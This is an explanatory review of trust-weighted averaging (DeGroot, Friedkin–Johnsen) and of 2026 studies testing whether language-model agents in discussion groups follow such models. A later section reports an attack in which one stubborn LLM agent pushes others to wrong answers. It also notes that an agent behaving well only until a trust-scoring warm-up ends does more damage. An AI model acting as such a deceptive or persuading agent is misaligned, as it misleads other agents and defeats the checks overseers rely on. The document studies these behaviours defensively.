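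Brandts and colleagues tested the prediction on people. Groups of four had a paper diagram of the network, received one noisy signal each about an unknown number, and exchanged estimates for sixteen periods. They then repeated the task with three new numbers. Participants earned more the closer their estimates were to the target, which gave them a reason to correct for repetition. In a balanced network, where everyone spoke to and listened to two others, estimates moved towards equal weights. In the network above, they moved towards the unequal weights, coming close to the predicted percentages as participants gained experience.

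An earlier experiment had a different result on who gains influence. In *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012), an agent's influence also rose with the number of others it listened to. Brandts and colleagues ran new sessions on that experiment's unbalanced network, and the simpler averaging model again fitted the new data. In both experiments, people failed to correct fully for repetition.

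### Sending observations or sending estimates

Agents could avoid double counting by passing on raw observations labelled with the observer's name, so that each agent could count every observation once. This takes more memory and messages than averaging, and an agent would still have to decide how much to trust observers it has never dealt with.

The choice looks different when the environment changes while the agents are talking. Kong, Leonard and Hein (2026), in *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making*, simulated 512 agents on a random network, with eight neighbours each on average. The true state is −1 or +1 and switches from time to time. In every step, each agent makes a new noisy observation o and forms the estimate

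(o + ω × the sum of its neighbours' last messages) / (1 + kω),

where k is its number of neighbours and ω is the weight of one message relative to its own observation. In one version the messages are observations, and in another they are estimates, as in DeGroot's model. In a third version, agents round their estimates to a few permitted values before sending them.

To see the difference, leave out the noise and take k = 8 and ω = 0.5. All agents have settled on −1 when the state switches to +1. Their estimates then develop as follows:

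| Steps after the switch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents send observations | −0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agents send estimates | −0.6 | −0.28 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Agents send estimates rounded to −1 or +1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Agents that send observations are right two steps after a change, whereas agents that send estimates need four steps to get the sign right, because old observations keep circulating. This repetition also filters out noise, since the estimates carry information from agents further away. Under the approximation that Kong and colleagues use, with independent noise, the variance of a settled estimate in this example is 12% of a single observation's if agents send observations, and about 4% if they send estimates.

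In this example, agents that send only −1 or +1 never notice the change, because an agent whose eight neighbours all send −1 switches only if its own observation exceeds ωk = 4. That takes a very large error when the true state is 1. In the simulations, accuracy in every version rose with ω at first and then declined. The decline was gradual when agents sent observations or estimates, but with rounded messages accuracy fell abruptly, to below what agents achieved by ignoring each other. The same happened when agents sent exact estimates but used only the few strongest messages.

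A larger set of permitted messages reduces the problem, as does feedback from payoffs that lets agents stop listening to others for a while. With ω = 4, a group that would otherwise have stayed stuck began to follow the environment again. Agents with few neighbours respond first to a change because their threshold ωk is lowest. This is an argument against connecting every agent to every other, at least when agents report yes-or-no decisions.

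### Is it rational to keep averaging?

Lehrer and Wagner argue that an agent who respects the others' judgement must average its opinion with theirs. Refusing would amount to giving everyone else a weight of zero, which contradicts that respect. After one round the agents usually still disagree but still respect each other, so the same argument applies again, and on this view it would be dogmatic to stop before they agree.

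Averaging again after the first round is hard to justify. In the distance example, the first messages already tell each agent the other's reading, so later rounds add no evidence about the car. The agents' estimates still differ because they disagree about how reliable each of them is. Agent 1's weights make sense if agent 2's error variance is four times its own, while agent 2's weights make sense if agent 1's is one and a half times its own. Repeated averaging ends up giving agent 1's reading twice the weight of agent 2's, but neither agent has given any reason to believe that this ratio is right.

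Lehrer and Wagner offer a second interpretation, in which successive rounds represent levels of expertise, first about the question, then about who is an expert on it, then about who can judge that, and so on. Martini and Sprenger reply that nobody could rationally give fifth-order expertise as much importance as first-order expertise. They also object that the first interpretation cannot represent an agent who observes badly but is good at recognising competent observers, since a fixed trust matrix uses the same number for both abilities.

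Their other objections concern how agents choose the weights and what they average. Agents may respect each other for reputation more than for accuracy. If they fix their weights before they see the estimates, a reading of 100 m gets its full weight however implausible it looks. Respect alone also doesn't explain why the average should be linear. The result of averaging probabilities linearly depends on whether agents update on new evidence before or after they average. Suppose two drones assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to a pedestrian being present, and both then receive evidence that is four times as likely if there is a pedestrian as if there isn't. Averaging before updating gives 0.80, while updating first gives 0.94 and 0.50, which average to 0.72. Geometric pooling gives 0.80 in either order.

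The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that linear averaging of experts' opinions is compatible with Bayesian updating only in trivial cases. The basic objection is that averaging uses only the experts' numbers, while a Bayesian also considers the evidence behind those numbers and how much of it the experts share.

However, Martini and Sprenger mention work that represents Lehrer and Wagner's rounds as a series of Bayesian updates, so the procedure isn't irrational in principle. They favour a view they developed with Mark Colyvan, on which the model describes social influence and suits decisions without a factual answer better than estimates of a quantity. That seems right as a reply to the claim that respect obliges agents to average until they agree. It is a weaker objection to averaging as an easy way to estimate a quantity, because the variance formula holds whatever the reasons behind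 the weights. For estimation, the weights need to reflect how accurate each agent is.

### Trust that agents earn on similar cases

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues have agents test each other's prediction models on their own private data. When a new case arrives, agent i picks out the N cases in its data that are most similar to it, asks all the models to predict them, and computes each model's mean squared error, MSE_ij. Its trust in agent j is then

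v_ij = (1/MSE_ij) / (1/MSE_i1 + … + 1/MSE_in).

The agents repeatedly average their predictions for a new case until they agree, then use new weights for the next case. They don't have to share their data or the inner workings of their models. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, as the agents' data grow, each model's influence weight approaches the inverse of its mean squared error near the case being predicted. These weights are the best ones if the models are unbiased and their errors are uncorrelated.

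In a simulation, five agents each fitted a linear model to a different part of a curve. The consensus had a mean squared error of 0.00046, less than a fiftieth of the error of plain averaging. The best single model had an error of 0.05, which was worse than plain averaging. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also compared methods on 15 combinations of a real dataset and a type of model. Plain averaging had a larger error than DeGroot's rule in all 15, by a median of 4% and at most 96%. A competing method set local weights with a validation dataset that wasn't available to DeGroot's rule. It did worse than DeGroot's rule in 12 of the 15 combinations and slightly better in three.

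The simulation also gives some support to repeated rounds. Averaging the agents' trust rows into one set of weights, without iterating, gave an error about 0.0002 higher. This is probably because an agent with plenty of data near the new case both predicts it well and judges other models well there, so the two abilities that Martini and Sprenger want to separate happen to go together here. Repeated rounds give such an agent's judgement of the others more weight, because each agent's influence is the trust it receives, weighted by the influence of those who give it.

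The method has the same weakness as the drones with identical software. It scores each model separately, so several models that make the same mistakes have too much combined influence. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't easily check independence in practice. As a partial safeguard, they recompute the consensus with each agent left out in turn, which shows how much the result depends on any one of them.

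### Learning which neighbours to ignore

Agents may have no labelled cases on which to test each other. In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022), they learn whom to trust by trial and error. The main experiments place 16 agents on a four-by-four grid. The correct value is always 1, but some agents are unreliable and always send 0. In each step, every reliable agent adopts one value at random from its own and those of the neighbours it trusts, instead of averaging them. It may then switch its trust in one neighbour on or off. It earns +1 if it and all its neighbours hold the correct value, and −1 otherwise.

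After 20,000 training episodes of 30 steps, the agents held the correct value more often than agents that trusted everyone. The advantage also appeared when unreliable agents sent 0 or 1 at random, and performance held up on grids of up to 100 agents. But the trained agents often distrusted reliable neighbours and kept their own value, and they frequently trusted neighbours that did not trust them.

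The design may explain this. An agent decides whom to trust based only on whom it currently trusts, not on what its neighbours send. The unreliable agents also keep their places throughout a run, so an agent can at most learn to avoid particular neighbours. Taken literally, the reward is always −1 for an agent beside a neighbour that always sends 0, so the agents that most need to learn get no useful signal. The reward also depends on the correct value, so someone must know that value during training.

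### One agent that ignores the rule

Good weights don't protect a group from an agent that refuses to update. *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) calls such an agent a "bot". In a connected finite network where everyone else averages, a single bot eventually brings all the others to its own value. The bot is the only closed group, so its influence is 1, even if it would have been only a thousandth had the bot followed the rule. Convergence can be slow. If 1,000 agents all trust each other equally and one becomes a bot, the others take about 690 rounds to move halfway to its value.

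Small errors in communication also add up. Suppose the two agents in the distance example each receive the other's estimate as 1 cm higher than the value sent. Their common estimate then rises by about 2.7 mm per round indefinitely, so after 1,000 rounds it is about 2.7 m too high.

Amir and colleagues propose a modified rule called ε-DeGroot, or granular DeGroot dynamics. An agent first computes the average y of its neighbours' views and compares it with its own view from two rounds before (the two-round gap is there for technical reasons). If that earlier view is within ε of y, the agent keeps it. Otherwise the agent moves from it only as far as the nearer end of the range from y − ε to y + ε. Each agent therefore stops a little short of its neighbours' average, and over many agents these small shortfalls add up until the bot has no further influence.

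We can calculate how far a bot's influence spreads along a long line of agents. Suppose the bot always reports a value 90 m too high, and all the others start at the true value. With ε = 0.1 m, the agents stop adjusting when each one that has changed its value is exactly 0.1 m below its neighbours' average. For d up to 30, the agent d places from the bot then ends 0.1 × (30 − d)² m too high, so the bot misleads only the nearest 29 agents on each side. Under ordinary averaging, everyone on a finite line would end up 90 m too high.

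Amir and colleagues prove a general version for large networks. For any desired accuracy and probability, there is an ε small enough that all agents far enough from every bot end up that close to the truth with at least that probability. This holds even if agents mishear each other by up to 0.9ε.

Under this rule, the agents learn the truth only approximately and may keep slightly different views forever. A smaller ε makes them more accurate but lets a bot mislead agents further away. With ε = 0.001 m, the bot on the line would mislead 299 agents on each side. The proof requires a limit on each agent's number of neighbours, and the number of agents within r links must grow more slowly than any exponential of a power of r. Grids meet this condition, but branching networks, where that number multiplies with every link, don't. The theorem also doesn't help a group as small as the four drones,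 because everyone in it is close to the bot.

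## Whether language-model agents behave like the model

Language models discuss a question by reading one another's messages and writing new ones, not by calculating weighted averages, so DeGroot's model can at best describe the result. It makes three testable predictions. An agent's new view should lie within the range spanned by its previous view and the views it has just read. The group should end at the influence-weighted average of its starting views. Disagreement should decay at the rate set by λ2. Seven studies from 2026 test one or more of these predictions. The prediction about speed held in the study that tested it most directly, but the prediction about the end point often failed.

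### Three rivals to plain averaging

Most of the studies compare DeGroot's rule with rules that add a fixed pull. In every round, agent i gives a share s of its new view to a fixed value a_i and the rest to the usual average:

x_i(t+1) = (1 − s)(v_i1 x_1(t) + … + v_in x_n(t)) + s a_i

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, published in 1990, a_i is the agent's starting view. A bias term uses the same value for every agent, such as an opinion the language model acquired in training. A hidden anchor is specific to one agent and can differ from its starting view, so researchers have to infer it from the agent's behaviour. The table shows where the two agents in the distance example end up if s = 0.1.

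| Rule | Fixed values for agents 1 and 2 (m) | Agent 1 ends at (m) | Agent 2 ends at (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | none | 12 | 12 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 10 and 16 | 11.69 | 12.63 |
| Bias term | 20 and 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hidden anchors | 18 and 21 | 18.84 | 19.31 |

The Friedkin–Johnsen agents never fully agree, but they stay within the range of their starting views. Agents following the other two rules can move outside that range.

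Each of the three rival models amounts to DeGroot's rule with extra agents. We get the bias term if we add a stubborn agent whose estimate is always 20 m and both original agents give it a tenth of their trust. The stubborn agent is the only closed group, so it has all the influence on the final estimate, however little the others trust it. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, every agent has a stubborn double that always holds that agent's starting view. Each double is a closed group, which is why the original agents usually don't reach consensus.

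### The right speed and the wrong end point

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had 20 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. Each agent started out in favour of the topic, neutral or against it. The researchers prompted it to give its own previous opinion a weight of 80% or 60%, depending on its character, and to divide the rest equally among its neighbours. A second language model scored the messages, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

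The agents usually came close to agreement. Over 315 experiments, the standard deviation of their final scores averaged 0.083. In another 108 experiments, the prompts described the same characters without giving percentages, and the average was 0.165, so stating the weights seems to have helped the agents agree. In 110 experiments with a wider range of self-trust, disagreement halved in about the number of rounds predicted from λ2.

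The final scores, however, differed from the influence-weighted average by a mean of 0.32. Twenty starting views drawn evenly from for, neutral and against mostly cancel out, so DeGroot's model puts nearly all these groups close to 0.5. An error of 0.32 means that many of them ended well to one side. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the model's prediction was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. In further experiments, groups that started with a large majority against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that started with a large majority in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, the agents leaned in favour instead.

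A bias term can explain both results. In the distance example with a 20 m bias, the two agents' estimates are 10 cm apart after four rounds, at about 14.8 m, and then both drift to 20 m. The trust weights largely determine how fast the agents agree but don't affect their final estimates.

The pull must be fairly weak, because it also speeds up agreement by replacing λ2 with (1 − s)λ2. If λ2 is 0.9, a pull of s = 0.02 shortens the halving time from 6.6 to 5.5 rounds. But even this weak pull reduces the combined weight of the starting views to 20% after 80 rounds.

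### A pull towards one opinion

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues measured such a pull in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026). They had 30 agents on random networks post messages about climate change, vaccines or gun control. The agents ran on models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. A program scored each post from −1 to 1 by comparing it with one text in favour and one against. The researchers then fitted eight rules to some of the runs and tested them on the others.

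Adding a bias term reduced the accumulated error in the group's mean opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56% to 66% for Qwen3. Gemma 3 fell in between, except on climate change, where the simpler rules already fitted well and the bias term made the error slightly larger. Adding a pull towards the starting view made almost no difference, and its fitted weight was at most 0.04, compared with 0.17 to 0.37 for the bias. Giving more weight to like-minded neighbours didn't help much either.

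For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the fitted rule gives a weight of 0.669 to an agent's current view, 0.004 to its neighbours' views, 0.038 to its starting view and 0.289 to a fixed opinion of 0.85. Under this rule, a group that all starts at −1 ends at 0.64, and one that all starts at 1 ends at 0.87. The rule belongs to the same family of averaging models, but the agents' conversation has almost no effect on the result. Neighbours had more influence in most of the other cases, with weights of up to 0.17.

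Probine and colleagues point out that the bias term, which represents the fixed opinion, may capture effects of the prompts and the scoring as well as any leaning in the language model itself. For example, if the program scored strongly opposed posts too close to the middle, the fit would show a pull that wasn't there. The prompts also reminded agents of their assigned stance before each post. This should strengthen the pull towards the starting view, so the small weight on that view is surprising, but the reminders may have made the agents respond less to their neighbours.

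### Leaving the range of views

An agent with a bias or a hidden anchor can move beyond every view it has heard. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) observed this in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, where groups of three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. Each agent gave probabilities for its top five candidates and then revised them five times, each time after reading one neighbour's answer. The study tested three language models, with 30 runs with each model. In 77% of the runs with Llama-3.1-70B, an agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value in the group. This happened in 23% of the runs with Qwen3-32B and 27% of those with gpt-oss-20b.

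Leaving the range can be reasonable, since independent observations that agree justify more confidence than either does alone. But these three agents had all read the same symptoms, so a neighbour's agreement gave them little new evidence. Llama moved the most and ended with the correct diagnosis least often, in 43% of runs against 57% for each of the others.

To test whether hidden anchors explain the movement, Pokharel and Dantu fitted each rule to two runs of a case and used it to predict the changes in the third. The table gives R², the share of the variation in these changes that a rule predicts. A negative value means the rule does worse than always predicting the average change.

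| Language model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The averaging rule needs anchors to describe Llama's behavior. For gpt-oss, plain averaging works better than a rule with anchors but still predicts only 13% of the variation. The rule with anchors fit all three models best on the runs used for fitting, but this is weak evidence for it because it has the most adjustable parameters.

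*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, revised a probability in a single update. Each model read a chat history in which it appeared to have already stated a probability for a claim, followed by a message giving a peer's probability. Dhayalkar calculated the new probability from the probabilities the model assigned to the digits of its answer, which avoids the randomness of sampled text. The 45 claims included true statements, popular myths and open questions. Of the 73,080 measurements, 2,520 were controls without a peer.

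Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of updates ended outside the range between the agent's old view and the peer's. Models also change their answers when no peer speaks. If we count only updates that went against this drift, the figures are 4% to 38%. When the two views were at least 0.30 apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer.

Dhayalkar argues that moves away from a peer rule out DeGroot's model, because no non-negative weights on the two views can produce them. That is true if the two agents are the only sources, but a third opinion can also cause such a move. For example, suppose an agent at 0.35 hears 0.80 from a peer and gives a weight of 0.7 to its own view, 0.1 to the peer's and 0.2 to a fixed opinion of 0.05. Its new view is 0.335, which is further from the peer's even though all the weights are positive.

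The experiment makes such a pull likely, because the model appears to have stated a probability that it never chose and may return to the one it would have chosen. Some of the moves away might therefore have happened even if there had been no peer. A bias term may not explain all of them, but they are weaker evidence of active repulsion than they seem.

### What the network can predict

Dhayalkar also ran 640 groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds. The gap between the highest and lowest views, which can't grow under averaging, grew in 6% to 26% of the rounds, depending on the language model. Dhayalkar then simulated groups of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds, using update rules fitted to the single exchanges. How well the network was connected explained essentially none of the variation in the final mean. Dhayalkar concludes that the choice of network hardly matters.

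This result is consistent with DeGroot's model. The measure of connection was the network's algebraic connectivity, which is also written λ2 but is calculated from the links alone and rises as the network becomes better connected. Like the second eigenvalue of V, it predicts how fast agents agree, but not what they agree on. If starting views are scattered at random over 10,000 agents and no agent dominates, their influence-weighted average is close to their plain average on any network. DeGroot's model would then also predict that the network has little effect on the final mean.

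Dhayalkar also says the classical theory assumes a constant group mean. But DeGroot's model keeps the mean constant only when the columns of V also sum to 1. In the distance example, the mean falls from 13 m to 12 m.

The relation between the starting and final means is better evidence against DeGroot's model. In groups this large, it predicts that raising the starting mean by 0.1 raises the final mean by about 0.1. In the simulations, the final mean rose by less than 0.05 for seven of the eight language models. For four of the language models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the simulated groups ended up believing most of the myths. The wording of the messages also affected the final mean, which a trust matrix with fixed weights can't represent. With everything else the same, groups of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ended at a mean of 0.30 when messages were assertive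 and 0.61 when they were hedged.

### Why other studies find a good fit

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came to a more favourable conclusion. Five agents assigned different stances discussed an invented person for 20 rounds, and a program scored the sentiment of their messages. The researchers then fitted a trust matrix to the scores. The remaining error was 0.0087 for DeepSeek V3, 0.11 for Qwen2.5, 0.33 for GPT-4o mini, 0.47 for Llama 3.3 and 1.10 for Mistral Large.

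A small error is only weak evidence that the agents follow the model, because the researchers chose the weights after seeing the scores, and a five-agent matrix has 20 free weights. Once all five agents have the same constant score, any trust matrix predicts the next round perfectly, so quick agreement alone produces a good fit. The fitted weights also changed a great deal between two discussions among five different language models. DeepSeek V3's fitted weight on Qwen2.5 was 0.76 in one discussion and zero in the other, where the prompts also included each agent's first opinion.

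In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) found that the Friedkin–Johnsen model fits the behavior of language-model agents well. Their agents answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and software tools, reporting a probability for each option over ten rounds of discussion. Across six language models, R² ranged from 0.85 to 0.98. When the researchers fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to the rounds through round seven and used it to predict the last three, R² ranged from 0.77 to 0.97.

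The model even roughly predicted the groups' final estimates in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each agent received a noisy signal about an unknown number, and some prompts told agents to hold on to their own signal. The researchers weighted each signal by its influence, which they calculated from the network and from how strongly each agent held on to its signal. The weighted average predicted the groups' estimates with an R² of 0.74. When the prediction rose by 1, the estimate rose by 0.88 on average.

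The studies differ in ways that could explain much of this disagreement:

| Study | Source of the starting views | Measure of a view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazici and colleagues | Assigned stance | Sentiment of messages | End point missed |
| Probine and colleagues | Assigned stance | Similarity to two texts | Bias term needed |
| Dhayalkar | Assigned probability | Probabilities of digits | Drift decides the end point |
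| He and colleagues | Assigned stance on an invented person | Sentiment of messages | Averaging fits some models |
| Pokharel and Dantu | The agent's own diagnosis | Stated probabilities | Anchors needed for Llama |
| Abedini and colleagues | Mostly the agent's own answer | Stated probabilities | Friedkin–Johnsen fits |
| Liu and colleagues | Noisy signal about a number | Stated number | Weighted average roughly holds |

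When an agent answers a question by itself, its starting view is the language model's own opinion. A pull towards the starting view is then almost the same as a pull towards that opinion, so a Friedkin–Johnsen model can fit the language model's bias as attachment to the starting view. Probine and colleagues could separate the two pulls when stances were assigned at random, because the pulls then went in different directions. The topic also matters, since a language model may well have learned a leaning on vaccines or Bitcoin, but probably not on Noah or an unknown number.

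The measures of fit aren't comparable either. Abedini and colleagues scored predictions of the agents' views, while Pokharel and Dantu scored predictions of how those views changed. If most agents settle within a few rounds, a rule that predicts no further change will get the later views nearly right but explain none of the changes. An R² of 0.95 in the first study and 0.13 in the second therefore don't necessarily describe very different behaviour. Llama and gpt-oss also behaved differently on the same diagnoses with the same prompts, so the choice of language model makes a difference too.

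### One stubborn agent among language models

Abedini and colleagues tested how much damage a single agent can do by repeatedly defending a wrong answer. They placed one such agent in groups of six and measured how many of the others switched from the right answer to a wrong one, on questions that the group otherwise got right. When the stubborn agent was at the centre of a star network, where all messages pass through it, 65% switched. When all the agents could read each other's messages, 33% switched, and when the stubborn agent was at the edge of the star, 24% did.

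The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts this order. Suppose each of the five other agents' final views is 20% its own starting view and 80% what it hears, and any agent that hears the stubborn agent alongside others gives it a fifth of that 80%. The stubborn agent's view then makes up 80% of the others' average final view if it is at the centre, 44% if everyone reads everyone, and 28% if it is at the edge.

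Under DeGroot's rule, lowering the others' trust in a stubborn agent only delays their convergence to its view, unless the trust falls to zero. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, where agents are also pulled toward their own starting views, lower trust reduces the stubborn agent's share of the others' final views. In the group where everyone reads everyone, cutting the trust it receives from 20% to 2% lowers that share from 44% to 7%. Adding more agents also lowers it, as does making the others more stubborn, although that makes agreement harder.

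Abedini and colleagues tested a defence based on this idea. The system's owner occasionally checks agents on questions with known answers and writes a trust score next to each agent's messages. The other agents are prompted to follow those with high scores. When the owner set the scores in a warm-up phase, the stubborn agent did less damage with all five language models tested. For Qwen3-235B, the share of agents that switched to a wrong answer fell from 22% to 3%. When the owner skipped the warm-up and instead updated the scores from time to time, the share fell for four models but rose from 10% to 16% for MiniMax-M2.5.

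When trust scores stayed fixed after the warm-up, an agent that behaved well only until the warm-up ended did more damage than it would have with no defence. Updating the scores afterwards removed most of this extra damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no trust scores. The defence also requires questions with known answers, which drones at a roundabout may not have.

Dhayalkar's simulations seem to contradict the finding that one stubborn agent can dominate. Even when 10% of the agents kept their probability fixed at 0.95, the final mean moved by at most 0.15. If every other agent had moved halfway towards one random neighbour's probability in each round, 30 rounds would have raised a mean of 0.5 to about 0.86. The stubborn agents mainly prevented consensus instead. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero.

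But the two kinds of stubborn agent have little in common. The stubborn agent in a group of six writes arguments, has instructions to persuade, and reaches everyone directly or through one other agent. In the simulations, a stubborn agent is a fixed number, and each of the other agents meets one about three times in 30 rounds. The other agents' updates also include the language model's own drift, which can counteract the stubborn agents' influence.

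The loss of consensus may result partly from the definition, which requires the standard deviation of all views to be below 0.12. If 10% of the agents are stubborn and hold 0.95, and all the others agree exactly on 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.135. Such a run would not count as a consensus if the calculation includes the stubborn agents.

### When each agent holds a different clue

In the experiments on opinions, agents disagree about a topic they all know equally well. Agents with different observations have a harder task, because the right answer may depend on facts that only one of them knows. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. In these tasks, the facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what each member alone knows.

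*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one of them, four agents choose where to evacuate people: a hill, a town behind a tunnel or a city across a bridge. All four know that the city has hotels with supplies and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill. One agent also knows that the river's surface is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two agents hold the facts that rule out the tunnel.

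Agents that behaved exactly as DeGroot's model predicts would fail this task, whatever the trust matrix, because they would only average their first opinions. If each agent gives the hill a probability of 0.1, every weighted average is also 0.1. To solve the task, the agents have to move outside the range of their first opinions, which they can do only by exchanging the reasons for them.

Language models mostly fail as well. Across 15 models, groups reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Li and colleagues found that agents can use a fact once somebody mentions it. But agents don't consider that others may know unmentioned facts, so they choose the answer that the shared facts support. Larger groups did worse. People have the same difficulty, though less severely. On three of the tasks, human groups improved from 12.5% accuracy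 before discussion to 38.5% after it, while groups of GPT-4.1 agents improved from 0.8% to 23.3%.

### Who reads whom, and who speaks next

Who reads whose messages can make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues model an agent with limited attention that listens mainly to prominent sources. Each source has a score based on how much the agent sees of it and how central it is in the network. The agent gives each source a weight proportional to its score raised to the power 1/β, where β is the width of attention. If three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, narrowing β from 1 to 0.5 raises the top source's share of the total weight from 50% to about 66%.

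| Width of attention β | Weight on source 1 | Weight on source 2 | Weight on source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 33% | 32% |

Narrow attention leads to herding, in which nearly everyone follows the same few sources. Liu and colleagues prove that if one source outranks all others and attention is narrow enough, a group of any size is equivalent to at most eight independent observers. In their model, wide attention gives every observation equal influence only if listening is mutual and all agents have the same number of neighbours.

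They tested this on 12 HiddenBench problems with 24 agents running a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, placing a confident but wrong agent at the centre of the network. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 0.64. Without the wrong agent, narrow attention did no such harm. The researchers set β themselves and used it to decide which messages each agent could read, so these results don't show how narrow language models' attention is. DySCo similarly limits the messages each agent reads.

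Liu and colleagues also tried a correction that keeps attention narrow but lowers the weight of any source that attracts more than its share. When all sources receive the same total weight, every agent has equal influence. With one correction per round, accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.61 during the discussion.

Another approach is to choose who speaks next. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ask all agents for their probabilities after every message. A controller then decides whether the next speaker should challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or contribute a new fact. It picks the agent whose probabilities are furthest from the group's average for a challenge or an explanation, and the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. In tests with 12 language models, this method was more accurate than fixed speaking orders and unstructured discussion, and sometimes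 more accurate than agents that had all the evidence from the start. Averaging would pull a dissenting agent towards the rest, whereas the controller can have that agent speak in case it has information the others lack.

### The missing test

None of these studies combines conflicting observations of one scene with explicit weights for how much to trust each observer. Yazici and colleagues state weights, but for opinions rather than observations. Abedini and colleagues show trust scores to agents that all see the same question. Liu and colleagues give agents conflicting signals about one number, but the weights come from the agents' positions in the network rather than their reliability. In the hidden-profile tasks, the agents' separate facts complement each other rather than conflict.

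The studies also don't test the strongest language models of late 2026. The most recent models they test include Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax-M2.5, and Dhayalkar measured single updates in far smaller models. Dhayalkar's method would be difficult to apply to the leading models because their developers often don't release the full probabilities behind each answer.

A first test could use the distance example. One agent would read a report that the car is at 10 m and the other a report that it is at 16 m, and their prompts would state the example's trust weights. DeGroot's model predicts that they agree on 12 m, or on 14 m if they swap reports. If they ended at the same distance both times, a bias would be a likelier explanation than trust-weighted averaging. A capable model might recognise the problem and do the arithmetic, so the test would also need versions in which the reports describe the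 scene in words.
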